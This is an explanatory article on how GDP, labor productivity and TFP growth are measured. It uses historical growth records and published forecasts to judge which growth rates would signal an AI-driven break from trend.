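# Which productivity and GDP growth rates would signal an AI-driven break from trend

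## What do GDP and productivity growth measure, and what is a break from trend?

Economic growth is the increase, from one period to the next, in the goods and services that an economy produces. US output has grown by an average of 3.1 percent a year since 1947, as the economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Technologies such as electricity and the computer raised growth for a decade or two at a time before it fell back. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be another of these general-purpose technologies, which most industries use, or it may push growth to rates that no advanced economy has reached before. To find out which, economists rely on a few official statistics, mainly gross domestic product, labor productivity and total factor productivity.

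Expectations about AI's effect on growth differ widely. Mary Daly, writing for the San Francisco Fed (2026), compares AI to electricity, which gave cities commercial lighting from 1879 but did not transform factories until the 1920s. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, also thinks AI may spread the way earlier technologies did, though he mentions more extreme scenarios in which AI automates research and productivity grows much faster. An impressive new AI system does little to settle the disagreement, since someone who expects slow diffusion can accept that the system is impressive and still think firms will need twenty years to use it well. Output growth is a better test because the two views imply rates different enough that one could be shown wrong, provided everyone agrees beforehand on which numbers count.

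### Output, hours and capital

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a given period. Counting only final goods prevents double counting, because the price of a loaf already includes the flour. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* gives two ways to calculate the total. The first adds up everything that industry and government produce and subtracts what they use up in producing it. The second adds up consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. Subtracting imports matters for AI because a data center full of foreign chips raises both investment and imports. Hamilton makes this point about the third quarter of 2026, when AI investment was enormous but its net contribution to GDP was rather modest. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which leaves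 out price increases. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world.

Labor productivity is real output divided by hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its handbook of methods, counts the hours of employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers, including coffee breaks but not paid vacations. Its best-known productivity figure covers only nonfarm businesses. The bureau excludes government, households and the nonprofit institutions that serve them because statisticians estimate these sectors' output mostly from what their workers earn, a method that shows little or no productivity growth even if the workers become more productive. An AI system that halved the work of a tax authority would therefore not directly change this figure.

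Output per hour can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to strip that out. The official method goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow, who wrote output as

Q = A × f(K, L)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor, f is a function that turns the two into output, and A is a multiplier for the state of technology. If a firm doubles its machines and its workers and gets exactly twice the output, A has stayed where it was. If it gets more than twice, A has gone up.

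Nobody can observe A, so the bureau calculates its growth as what remains of output growth after subtracting capital growth times capital's share of income and labor growth times labor's share. These shares are the right weights only if markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output, and returns to scale are constant. Real economies meet these conditions imperfectly. Besides technical progress, the remainder includes anything else that raises output without more inputs, such as better management, economies of scale or a shift of workers toward more efficient firms. TFP is the closest thing in the official statistics to a measure of technical progress, but any error in the other terms ends up in it.

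Rearranging the terms gives the growth-accounting identity that connects the two kinds of productivity:

labor productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital share × growth in capital per hour)

Suppose TFP grows by 1 percent a year, capital per hour worked grows by 2.5 percent, and capital earns 40 percent of income. Labor productivity then grows by 1 + (0.4 × 2.5) = 2 percent. Half of that growth comes from TFP, or producing more with the same inputs, and half comes from capital deepening, an increase in equipment, software or buildings per hour worked. If an investment boom doubles the growth of capital per hour to 5 percent, labor productivity growth rises to 3 percent, while TFP growth stays at 1 percent. When the boom ends, labor productivity growth falls back to 2 percent.

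This is why Sytsma warns that a temporary surge in investment can give a misleading signal about the long run. Capital deepening still matters, though. The extra output is real, and if AI works mainly through data centers and software, much of its early effect should appear as capital deepening. A rise in labor productivity without a rise in TFP doesn't show whether the economy has become better at producing things or has just bought a lot of equipment.

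Published breakdowns of productivity growth include one more term, for changes in the skill and experience of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), labor productivity in private nonfarm businesses rose 2.2 percent in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, capital deepening 0.9 and workforce composition 0.4 (the total differs slightly because of rounding). Capital grew 2.7 percent and hours 0.4 percent, so capital per hour grew about 2.3 percent. A contribution of 0.9 points therefore implies a capital share just under 0.4. In 2024, labor productivity grew 3.0 percent. Most of the slowdown came from TFP, whose contribution fell from 1.5 points to 0.8.

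### How productivity growth becomes GDP growth

Output grows because people work more hours or because they produce more in each hour, and for ordinary rates one can simply add the two:

output growth ≈ growth in hours + growth in output per hour

In the 2025 figures, 0.4 percent more hours and 2.2 percent more output per hour made 2.6 percent more output. (The sum works only when output and hours cover the same part of the economy. Adding business productivity to economy-wide hours will not give GDP growth exactly.)

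The same GDP growth can therefore come with very different productivity growth. A country with a fast-growing workforce might reach 3 percent through 2 percent more hours and 1 percent more output per hour. A country whose workforce has stopped growing needs the full 3 percent from productivity. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that UK output was 2.0 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but hours had fallen by 0.5 percent, so output per hour was up 2.5 percent. Similarly, the US economy grew by around 2.5 percent a year over three years in which employment growth slowed to near zero, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026).

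A GDP threshold alone is therefore a poor way to detect modest changes. Immigration can raise GDP growth by a percentage point without any help from technology, and an aging population can hide a productivity gain of the same size. If firms use AI to produce the same output with 3 percent fewer hours, and the workers they lay off find no other jobs, labor productivity rises by about 3 percent while GDP stays the same. Labor productivity and TFP are better indicators of small shifts. If GDP grows by 20 or 30 percent a year, the distinction hardly matters, because no workforce grows nearly that fast.

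### Annualized rates, yearly rates and doubling times

US agencies usually report quarterly growth as an annualized rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis gives an example from 2003, when real GDP rose 0.99 percent, from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth. Compounded over four quarters, that becomes 4.0 percent. Annualizing makes quarterly growth easier to compare with annual growth, but it also magnifies every fluctuation in the data roughly fourfold.

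A year-on-year rate compares a quarter with the same quarter one year earlier, so it covers four quarters of actual change. It can differ a lot from the annualized rate. In the third quarter of 2025, US labor productivity rose at an annualized 4.9 percent on the first estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), but by only 1.9 percent over the year. A year later, the annualized figure was 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and the year-on-year figure was 2.1 percent, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Annualized GDP growth is just as volatile. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second, 0.2 percent in the fourth and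 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

The most extreme case came during the pandemic. US GDP grew at an annualized 33 percent in the third quarter of 2020 as the economy reopened after a collapse, but output was still 2.8 percent lower than a year before (EconoFact, *Is there a single value of GDP growth*, 2021). A threshold of 30 percent growth with no stated period would have given a false signal. A threshold for trend growth has to refer to growth over at least a year, and over several years if the change is small.

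Percentage changes in growth are also easy to misread. If growth rises from 2 percent to 3 percent, it has increased by one percentage point, or by 50 percent. "AI will add 1 percent" could mean that growth is one percentage point higher every year or that the economy becomes 1 percent larger once. Over a few decades, the first would make the economy much larger than the second.

Growth compounds, so doubling times make growth rates easier to interpret. The Bureau of Economic Analysis computes average annual growth with a variant of the compound interest formula. Setting the final value in that formula to twice the initial value and solving for time gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate as a decimal.

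| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

An economy that grows by 2 percent a year will be about a quarter larger after twelve years. If it grew by 30 percent a year, it would be 23 times as large.

### A higher level or a faster rate

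A technology can make an economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year. If firms adopt AI over five years, and this raises output 10 percent above what it would otherwise have been but adds nothing more after that, growth runs at about 4 percent during those five years and then returns to 2 percent. Economists call this a level effect. If AI instead adds one percentage point to growth every year indefinitely, growth stays at 3 percent, which is called a growth effect.

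After five years, the level effect looks larger, with output 10 percent above the old path against 5 percent for the growth effect. At ten years the two are about even. At thirty, output is still 10 percent above the old path under the level effect but 34 percent above it under the growth effect. An observer with only the first five years of data would wrongly pick the level effect as the larger break, and more careful statistical analysis would not prevent the mistake, because the growth effect overtakes the level effect only in later years.

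Whether faster growth counts as lasting is a matter of degree. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, writes in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, that earlier general-purpose technologies raised yearly productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. That left output roughly 10 to 35 percent above its old path, and growth then slowed again. Strictly speaking, these booms were all drawn-out level effects. In practice, economists who speak of a new trend mean a faster rate that holds for about a decade.

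### Three kinds of break

Trend growth is the underlying growth rate, excluding quarterly noise and business-cycle swings. The San Francisco Fed's economists describe productivity growth as moving through regimes, long periods in which the trend is fairly stable before it shifts to a new level. A break is one of these shifts. It can come in three sizes, and people who argue about AI and growth often have different sizes in mind.

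The smallest break is a historical speed-up, in which the trend moves to a faster rate that the economy has reached before. Syverson considers a rise in US labor productivity growth from 1.5 percent, the pace of the 2010s, to 2.2 percent. After a decade, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise. That is a large gain, but he calls the speed-up "hardly unprecedented", since productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. If AI caused a speed-up of this size, its effect would be comparable to the computer's. It would be hard to attribute the change to AI with confidence, however, because other things have moved growth by similar amounts.

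The next category is unprecedented growth, a sustained rate that no leading economy has ever had. The definition is limited to leading economies because a country that starts far behind can copy existing machines and methods, as China did for decades, and so grow much faster than a country that has to wait for someone to invent them. Syverson mentions the claim of some AI boosters that productivity growth could rise by 5 to 10 percentage points a year for a few years, and observes that nobody has seen this across a whole economy. Growth that fast would mean AI was having an effect that electricity and computing did not.

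Explosive growth would be an even larger break from trend. The term usually means that gross world product grows by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the modern rate. The definition uses world output because an oil discovery can give a single small country a year of unusually fast growth.

Larger breaks from trend are easier to detect. The 0.7-point difference between Syverson's two rates is small compared with the swings of three or four points in annualized growth from one quarter to the next, so a speed-up of that historical size could be under way for years before the data showed it clearly. World output growth of 30 percent would be hard to miss, although the quarterly swings of 2020 are a reason to wait for a full year of data.

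## How fast did the economy grow under earlier technologies?

US GDP per person grew by an average of 1.96 percent a year from 1870 to 2010, according to *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* (Lindsey 2015). That average includes the effects of electric power, cars and the internet. If AI turned out to be as important as any of these, growth might stay at about 2 percent, because it took a steady supply of major inventions to keep it there. But the economy grew much faster than average for some stretches of a decade or more during those 140 years, so any claim that AI has broken the trend has to compare recent growth with growth in those periods.

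### Fast and slow eras since 1948

In 2021, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a breakdown of productivity growth in nonfarm businesses. The second column gives percent a year, and the others give percentage points.

| Period | Labor productivity | From TFP | From capital deepening | From workforce skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
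| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Since the Second World War, US productivity growth has alternated between roughly 3 percent and 1.5 percent a year, though economists date the shifts slightly differently. Kahn and Rich (2006), in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, put growth at close to 3 percent from 1948 to 1973, 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1995, and about 3 percent from 1996 until they wrote. It was back at about 1.5 percent in the 2010s.

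The growth rate for the slow period is less certain than it looks. Productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' current figures, but by only 0.8 percent a year from 2010 to 2018 in its 2021 analysis. Much of the gap comes from 2009 and 2010, when productivity jumped by 3.6 and 3.4 percent. Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, points out that firms cut hours much faster than output fell, so the jumps don't reflect better technology. Measuring AI's effect from a baseline of 0.8 percent instead of 1.5 percent would make any speed-up look 0.7 percentage points larger.

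Changes in TFP growth explain most of the difference between fast and slow eras. TFP's contribution ranged from zero to 2.0 percentage points a year, while that of capital deepening stayed between 0.7 and 1.3. A speed-up driven mainly by spending on data centers would therefore be unusual, and a capital contribution above 1.3 points for several years would be a postwar record. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 points in 2025, the same as its average since 1948.

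TFP also rises and falls with how hard firms use the workers and machines they already have. The economist John Fernald's utilization adjustment is meant to remove this effect. Murray reports that TFP growth on this measure was 0.5 percent a year in 1987–95, 2.0 percent in 1995–2004 and 0.4 percent in 2004–15. The adjustment hardly changes the overall pattern, though it raises measured growth during the boom by 0.2 percentage points, mostly because the 2001 recession left capacity idle.

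Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, estimate that US TFP grew 0.9 percent a year in 1899–1909 and 0.6 percent a year in the following decade. Growth rose to 1.6 percent in the 1920s and 1.9 percent in 1929–41, then peaked at 2.2 percent in 1960–73. TFP therefore grew about as fast during the Great Depression as during the internet boom. Crafts and Woltjer acknowledge that nobody fully understands this chronology. It suggests that a decade of fast TFP growth need not result from a famous invention.

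TFP figures also depend heavily on method. In 1957 Solow attributed seven-eighths of the rise in US output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to technological change. Later researchers who measured capital and skills more carefully found that TFP accounted for only about 20 percent of productivity growth in the late 20th century. Part of the difference is real, since Solow studied an exceptional period, but part arises because the later studies counted better machines and better-educated workers as inputs. A TFP threshold for AI makes sense only if the historical and new figures use the same method.

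### What steam, electricity and computing added

Growth accounting can also isolate a single technology's contribution to growth. Economists calculate capital deepening for that technology's equipment alone, then add the productivity gains of the industry that supplies it, weighted by the industry's size.

Steam shows why the results are often small. British steam horsepower per worker grew quickly from 1850 to 1870, by 5.2 percent a year, according to Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. But steam engines earned only 1.2 percent of national income, so they added 5.2 × 0.012, or about 0.06 percentage points a year, to labor productivity growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways, which Crafts counts as a steam technology, added 0.26. The total, 0.38 points, was steam's largest contribution in any period he studied.

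Crafts and Woltjer put the three great general-purpose technologies side by side, using somewhat different periods and a later set of estimates for steam:

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly labor productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–70 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–29 | 0.14 to 0.37 |
| | 1929–41 | 0.20 |
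| Computing and telecoms (US) | 1974–95 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–12 | 0.64 |

Steam took the longest to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but by 1830 Britain had only about 160,000 steam horsepower, no more than it got from water. The early low-pressure engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and high-pressure engines became economical in textile mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the 1840s. Steam's strongest effect on productivity therefore came 80 to 100 years after the patent. From 1760 to 1830, the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution, British output per hour grew by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year, so even an observer with modern statistics might not have found a break from trend during most of that period.

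Electricity gave its main boost to US growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, an estimate Crafts takes from the economic historian Paul David. Sytsma describes how early adopters replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but left the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which let them put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange machines to suit the flow of work. In the table, the lower figure for the 1920s covers only the electrical equipment and its suppliers. The higher figure adds an allowance for redesigned factories, based on David's comparison of how fast industries electrified with how much their TFP growth rose.

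Computing raised growth much sooner after its invention. The microchip dates from 1959, and by 1974–95 computing and telecoms were adding more to growth each year than steam or electricity ever had. Solow complained in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts and Woltjer think this should not have puzzled anyone, given how little earlier technologies had contributed at the same stage. Part of computing's lead comes from measurement, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and no comparable adjustment exists for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raises computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 percentage points, which is not enough to change the ranking.

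The delays have become shorter each time, but three cases are too few to predict the delay for AI, and their causes differed. Steam power needed better engineering, while electricity required managers to rethink their factories.

### Why technology booms look bigger than the technologies

In his Economic Innovation Group paper, Syverson estimates that past booms added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade or two. That seems to conflict with the estimates above. Steam always added less than half a point a year, as did electricity, even with the allowance for redesigned factories. Only computing reached 1.5 points, and only at its peak.

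Syverson measures how much faster the whole economy grew during the boom, whatever the cause, whereas growth accountants count only the growth they can trace to the technology's own equipment and suppliers. They miss some of the benefits to other industries. They also don't account for what firms would have bought instead, so their figures don't estimate how much slower growth would have been without the technology.

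Even for the 1990s, the best-documented case, computing explains anything from less than half of the acceleration in productivity to all of it, depending on the years and the estimates. According to Murray, labor productivity growth in US business rose from 1.55 percent a year in 1987–95 to 3.22 percent in 1995–2004, a gain of about 1.7 points. Computing's contribution, in the table above, rose by only about 0.7 points. But the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, whose estimates Crafts reproduces, found that it rose from 0.87 points in 1991–95 to 1.79 in 1996–2001. Total growth rose by 0.9 points over the same interval, so computing accounted for the entire speed-up. Oliner and Sichel's data stopped before productivity grew 4.3 percent in 2002 and 3.8 percent in 2003, after the technology boom had collapsed.

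The early 20th century was no more clear-cut. Crafts and Woltjer cite an estimate that the industries behind electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment produced only 38 percent of US TFP growth from 1899 to 1941.

### Catch-up growth is a poor yardstick

Several countries have grown far faster than the United States ever has. In Crafts and Woltjer's comparison, Japan grew fastest. Its output per hour rose 7.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1974, enough to multiply it fivefold. Output per hour rose 6.7 percent a year in Italy over the same period, 6.1 percent in Taiwan from 1960 to 1990, and about 5 percent in Singapore and South Korea. Total output grew even faster where the workforce was also expanding.

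The United States, the technological leader, grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1950 to 1974. The other countries could grow faster because they started so far behind. Gordon and Sayed (2019), in *The Industry Anatomy of the Transatlantic Productivity Growth Slowdown*, interpret western Europe's boom as the delayed adoption of inventions that had already raised American productivity in the first half of the twentieth century.

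Copying inventions accounted for only part of the rapid growth in Italy and East Asia. In 1960 Italy's TFP was 67 percent of the American level, but one estimate that Crafts and Woltjer cite puts the technology suited to Italy's mix of workers and machines at 94 percent of the American level. Most of the shortfall came from inefficient use of resources, such as having too many people working on farms. Moving workers between sectors added 1.4 percentage points a year to Italian growth during the boom. East Asia relied more on investment. In Singapore, capital deepening contributed 3.3 of the 5 percentage points of annual growth and TFP only 1.3, although economists have argued over the TFP figure for decades, with estimates as low as 0.2 percent a year.

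All these sources of growth weaken as a country approaches the leading economy. Japan's productivity growth fell by half, to 3.5 percent a year, in 1974–90, and France and Germany slowed to just over 3 percent. A leading economy already has plenty of capital and few farm workers left to move into other sectors, and it has to invent the kind of technology that Japan could import.

Catch-up growth does provide evidence of how fast a society can build factories and retrain people when the methods already exist. It seems a society can do this fast enough to grow 7 percent a year for more than two decades. If AI ever made invention much faster, this precedent would become more relevant to the leading economies.

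### The rates that AI would have to beat

The following calculation uses yearly figures from a Bureau of Labor Statistics table, *Changes in productivity and related data, business and nonfarm business sectors, 1948-2000*, to find the highest US averages over different lengths of time. The figures for the later boom are checked against the bureau's 2021 data.

| Length of period | Best average, nonfarm business | Best average, including farms |
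|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.9 percent (1950) | 8.5 percent (1950) |
| 5 years | 3.8 percent (1962–66) | 4.3 percent (1948–52) |
| 10 years | 3.2 percent (1957–66 and 1959–68) | 3.7 percent (1957–66) |
| 20 years | 3.0 percent (1949–68) | 3.5 percent (1948–67) |

The computer boom doesn't hold any of these records. Its best five years, 1999–2003, averaged 3.6 percent, and its best ten, 1996–2005, averaged 3.0 percent. (Revisions can change single years a lot. Growth in 1999 was 2.6 percent in the older table and 3.8 percent in the 2021 data, so a difference of a tenth or two between decades means little.)

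The nonfarm column is the fairer comparison for AI because the postwar figures that include farms got a large boost from the transformation of agriculture. That boost cannot happen again on the same scale, since farming is now only about 1 percent of US GDP. On the nonfarm measure, labor productivity growth of about 3 percent a year for ten years would match the computer boom and come close to the best postwar decade. Growth of 3.5 percent for ten years, or 4 percent for five, would beat every nonfarm record since 1948. Beating the records that include farms as well would take about 4 percent for ten years or 4.5 percent for five.

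In one data set that Crafts and Woltjer reproduce, US output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1913 to 1950. In another, it grew by only 1.9 to 2.5 percent a year in the decades between 1909 and 1941. The two are hard to reconcile unless growth in the 1940s was extraordinary. Twenty years at 3 percent would therefore equal the postwar nonfarm record but might not be the best long stretch in American history. Four percent for a decade would be clearly above the averages in both data sets.

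In its best era, total factor productivity (TFP) grew an average of 2.0 percent a year according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics and 2.2 percent according to Crafts and Woltjer. Ten years of growth at 2 percent would roughly match that era, and ten years at 2.5 percent would exceed it.

Forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity growth can be compared with these records only if they state a baseline. Adding 1.5 percentage points to the 1.5 percent average of 2007–19 gives 3 percent, similar to growth during the computer boom. Adding the same amount to 2.2 percent, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average both since 1947 and since late 2019, gives 3.7 percent, which is faster than nonfarm productivity grew in any postwar decade.

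GDP growth records are harder to beat than productivity records because hours worked grew faster in the past. Nonfarm business output rose by 4.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973. Labor productivity growth contributed 3.0 points of that, and growth in hours contributed most of the rest. Since late 2019, hours have grown by only 0.4 percent a year. If that continued, productivity growth of 3.0 percent would raise output by only about 3.4 percent a year, and productivity would have to grow by about 4.4 percent a year for output growth to reach 4.8 percent again.

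## How much growth is AI expected to add by 2030 and 2050?

Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 13 points. A gain at the bottom of that range would be too small to distinguish from the variation in growth since 1948, while a gain at the top would be unprecedented. Several of the estimates use the same short calculation and differ mainly in their inputs.

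### The task-based estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the calculation well known. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, divides the economy's work into tasks and estimates how much cheaper AI will make them. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that links savings on single activities to the productivity of the whole economy. If checking invoices makes up 1 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20 percent, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer inputs, so TFP is about 0.2 percent higher. For all tasks together:

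TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, Acemoglu estimates that about 20 percent of work is within AI's reach, based on ratings of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and similar systems could do. He assumes that only 23 percent of this work will be worth automating within ten years, because setting up AI for a task can cost more than it saves. In the experiments he draws on, AI cut labor costs by an average of 27 percent. Labor makes up a little over half of a task's cost, so AI reduces the total cost of the task by about 15.4 percent.

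0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) notes that this is only about 0.07 percentage points a year, and adds that 0.71 points a year would have seemed plausible. Acemoglu thinks even his estimate is probably too high, because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this brings the ten-year gain below 0.55 percent. US agencies publish productivity growth to the nearest tenth of a point, so an annual effect this small might not change the published number.

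The inputs are multiplied together, so moderate changes in each produce a large change in the result. Suppose AI can affect 40 percent of tasks, 46 percent of those are worth automating, and the saving is 27 percent. TFP then rises by 5 percent over ten years, or 0.5 points a year. With the same saving, raising the first two inputs to 60 and 80 percent increases the gain to 1.3 points a year.

These inputs are only illustrative, but Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a range of 0.5 to 1.3 points in 2024, according to the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Aghion and Bunel count the tasks that GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it, and their range reflects different assumptions about adoption and how many tasks are worth automating. They expect the faster growth to be temporary unless AI also automates the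 production of new ideas.

In 2024, OECD economists estimated that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. They estimated AI's reach sector by sector and allowed for the drag from sectors that make little use of it. In 2025, they estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The second range is higher partly because labor productivity growth also includes the effect of more capital per worker.

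Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on how comparable technologies spread. It projects that AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. AI would thus add 0.15 points a year to growth in the first decade but less than 0.04 points a year after 2055, so it would mainly raise the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate.

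### The official US forecast

In its February 2026 outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to raise TFP growth by a similarly small 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. Third Way notes that the previous outlook did not highlight generative AI. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that CBO expects output to be 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would be without AI.

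CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that GDP will grow by an average of only 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, even with a boost from AI. CBO lists an aging population and slow growth in the labor supply among the forces that offset faster productivity growth. Under this forecast, growth of 1.8 percent would therefore not mean that AI had no effect.

The adjustment is also much smaller than the uncertainty in CBO's growth forecast. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent, a range 34 times the size of the AI effect. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would now include a larger boost from AI, though he doubts anyone can know the right number.

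### How well the low estimates have aged

The estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel depend on ratings of what GPT-4 could do. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that low estimates consider only recent models, while high estimates assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Leaving out future models is a serious weakness in a ten-year forecast, because better models can raise all three inputs at once by doing more tasks, needing less setup for each and saving more time.

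Another objection, made in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important ones, above all its effect on research. It argues that even a modest change, such as more fields making discoveries with large amounts of computing power, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu's formula counts savings on existing tasks but not the new products and methods that faster research might bring. Those may not arrive within ten years, however, and the published version of his paper still implies a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year.

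### What economists and AI experts forecast

A survey can include effects that are hard to put into a formula. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy first on their overall expectations and then on the assumption that AI reaches one of three levels by 2030:

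- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

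The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, and respondents judge for themselves how widely people will use it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

The table shows each group's median forecasts, in percent a year. The 2030 figures are averages for 2025–29, and the 2050 figures for 2045–49. "AI experts" combines the company and policy groups.

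| | GDP, 2030 | GDP, 2050 | GDP, 2030, rapid AI | GDP, 2050, rapid AI | TFP, 2050 | TFP, 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent is close to the 2021–25 average of 2.4 percent but higher than most official and private forecasts for 2025–29, which cluster around 2 percent. The economists expect growth of 2.0 percent by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1.3 points more if it is rapid. In effect, they expect AI that surpasses people at most tasks to speed up growth about as much as past technology booms did, by Syverson's estimate.

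The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that, in their written explanations, forecasters most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited trade wars, aging, lower immigration and shortages of energy and chips. Some were skeptical that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

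Karger and colleagues describe the forecasts for rapid progress as large but not historically unprecedented. This is true of GDP, which grew by about 4.1 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, but less true of productivity. With rapid progress, the median economist expects labor productivity to grow by 4.0 percent a year in 2045–49, slightly faster than in the best five postwar years for nonfarm business. TFP growth of 2.5 percent would also exceed the average for the best postwar era.

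GDP growth looks more ordinary than productivity growth because the same economists expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. With a shrinking workforce, productivity growth of 4.0 percent can produce GDP growth of 3.5 percent.

There are reasons to treat the medians with caution. The survey displayed historical growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stuck too closely to them. Views about AI may also have changed. A separate expert panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than this one did, though its economic forecasts were much the same. The economists were also far from certain. Their typical range for growth in 2045–49 with rapid progress was 1 to 7 percent, with a 10 percent chance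 left on either side.

### Disagreement about the economy, not the AI

One might expect people who forecast fast growth to be those who expect powerful AI. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that this was the main source of disagreement. Karger and colleagues tested the idea by breaking down the total spread in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent |
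| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent |

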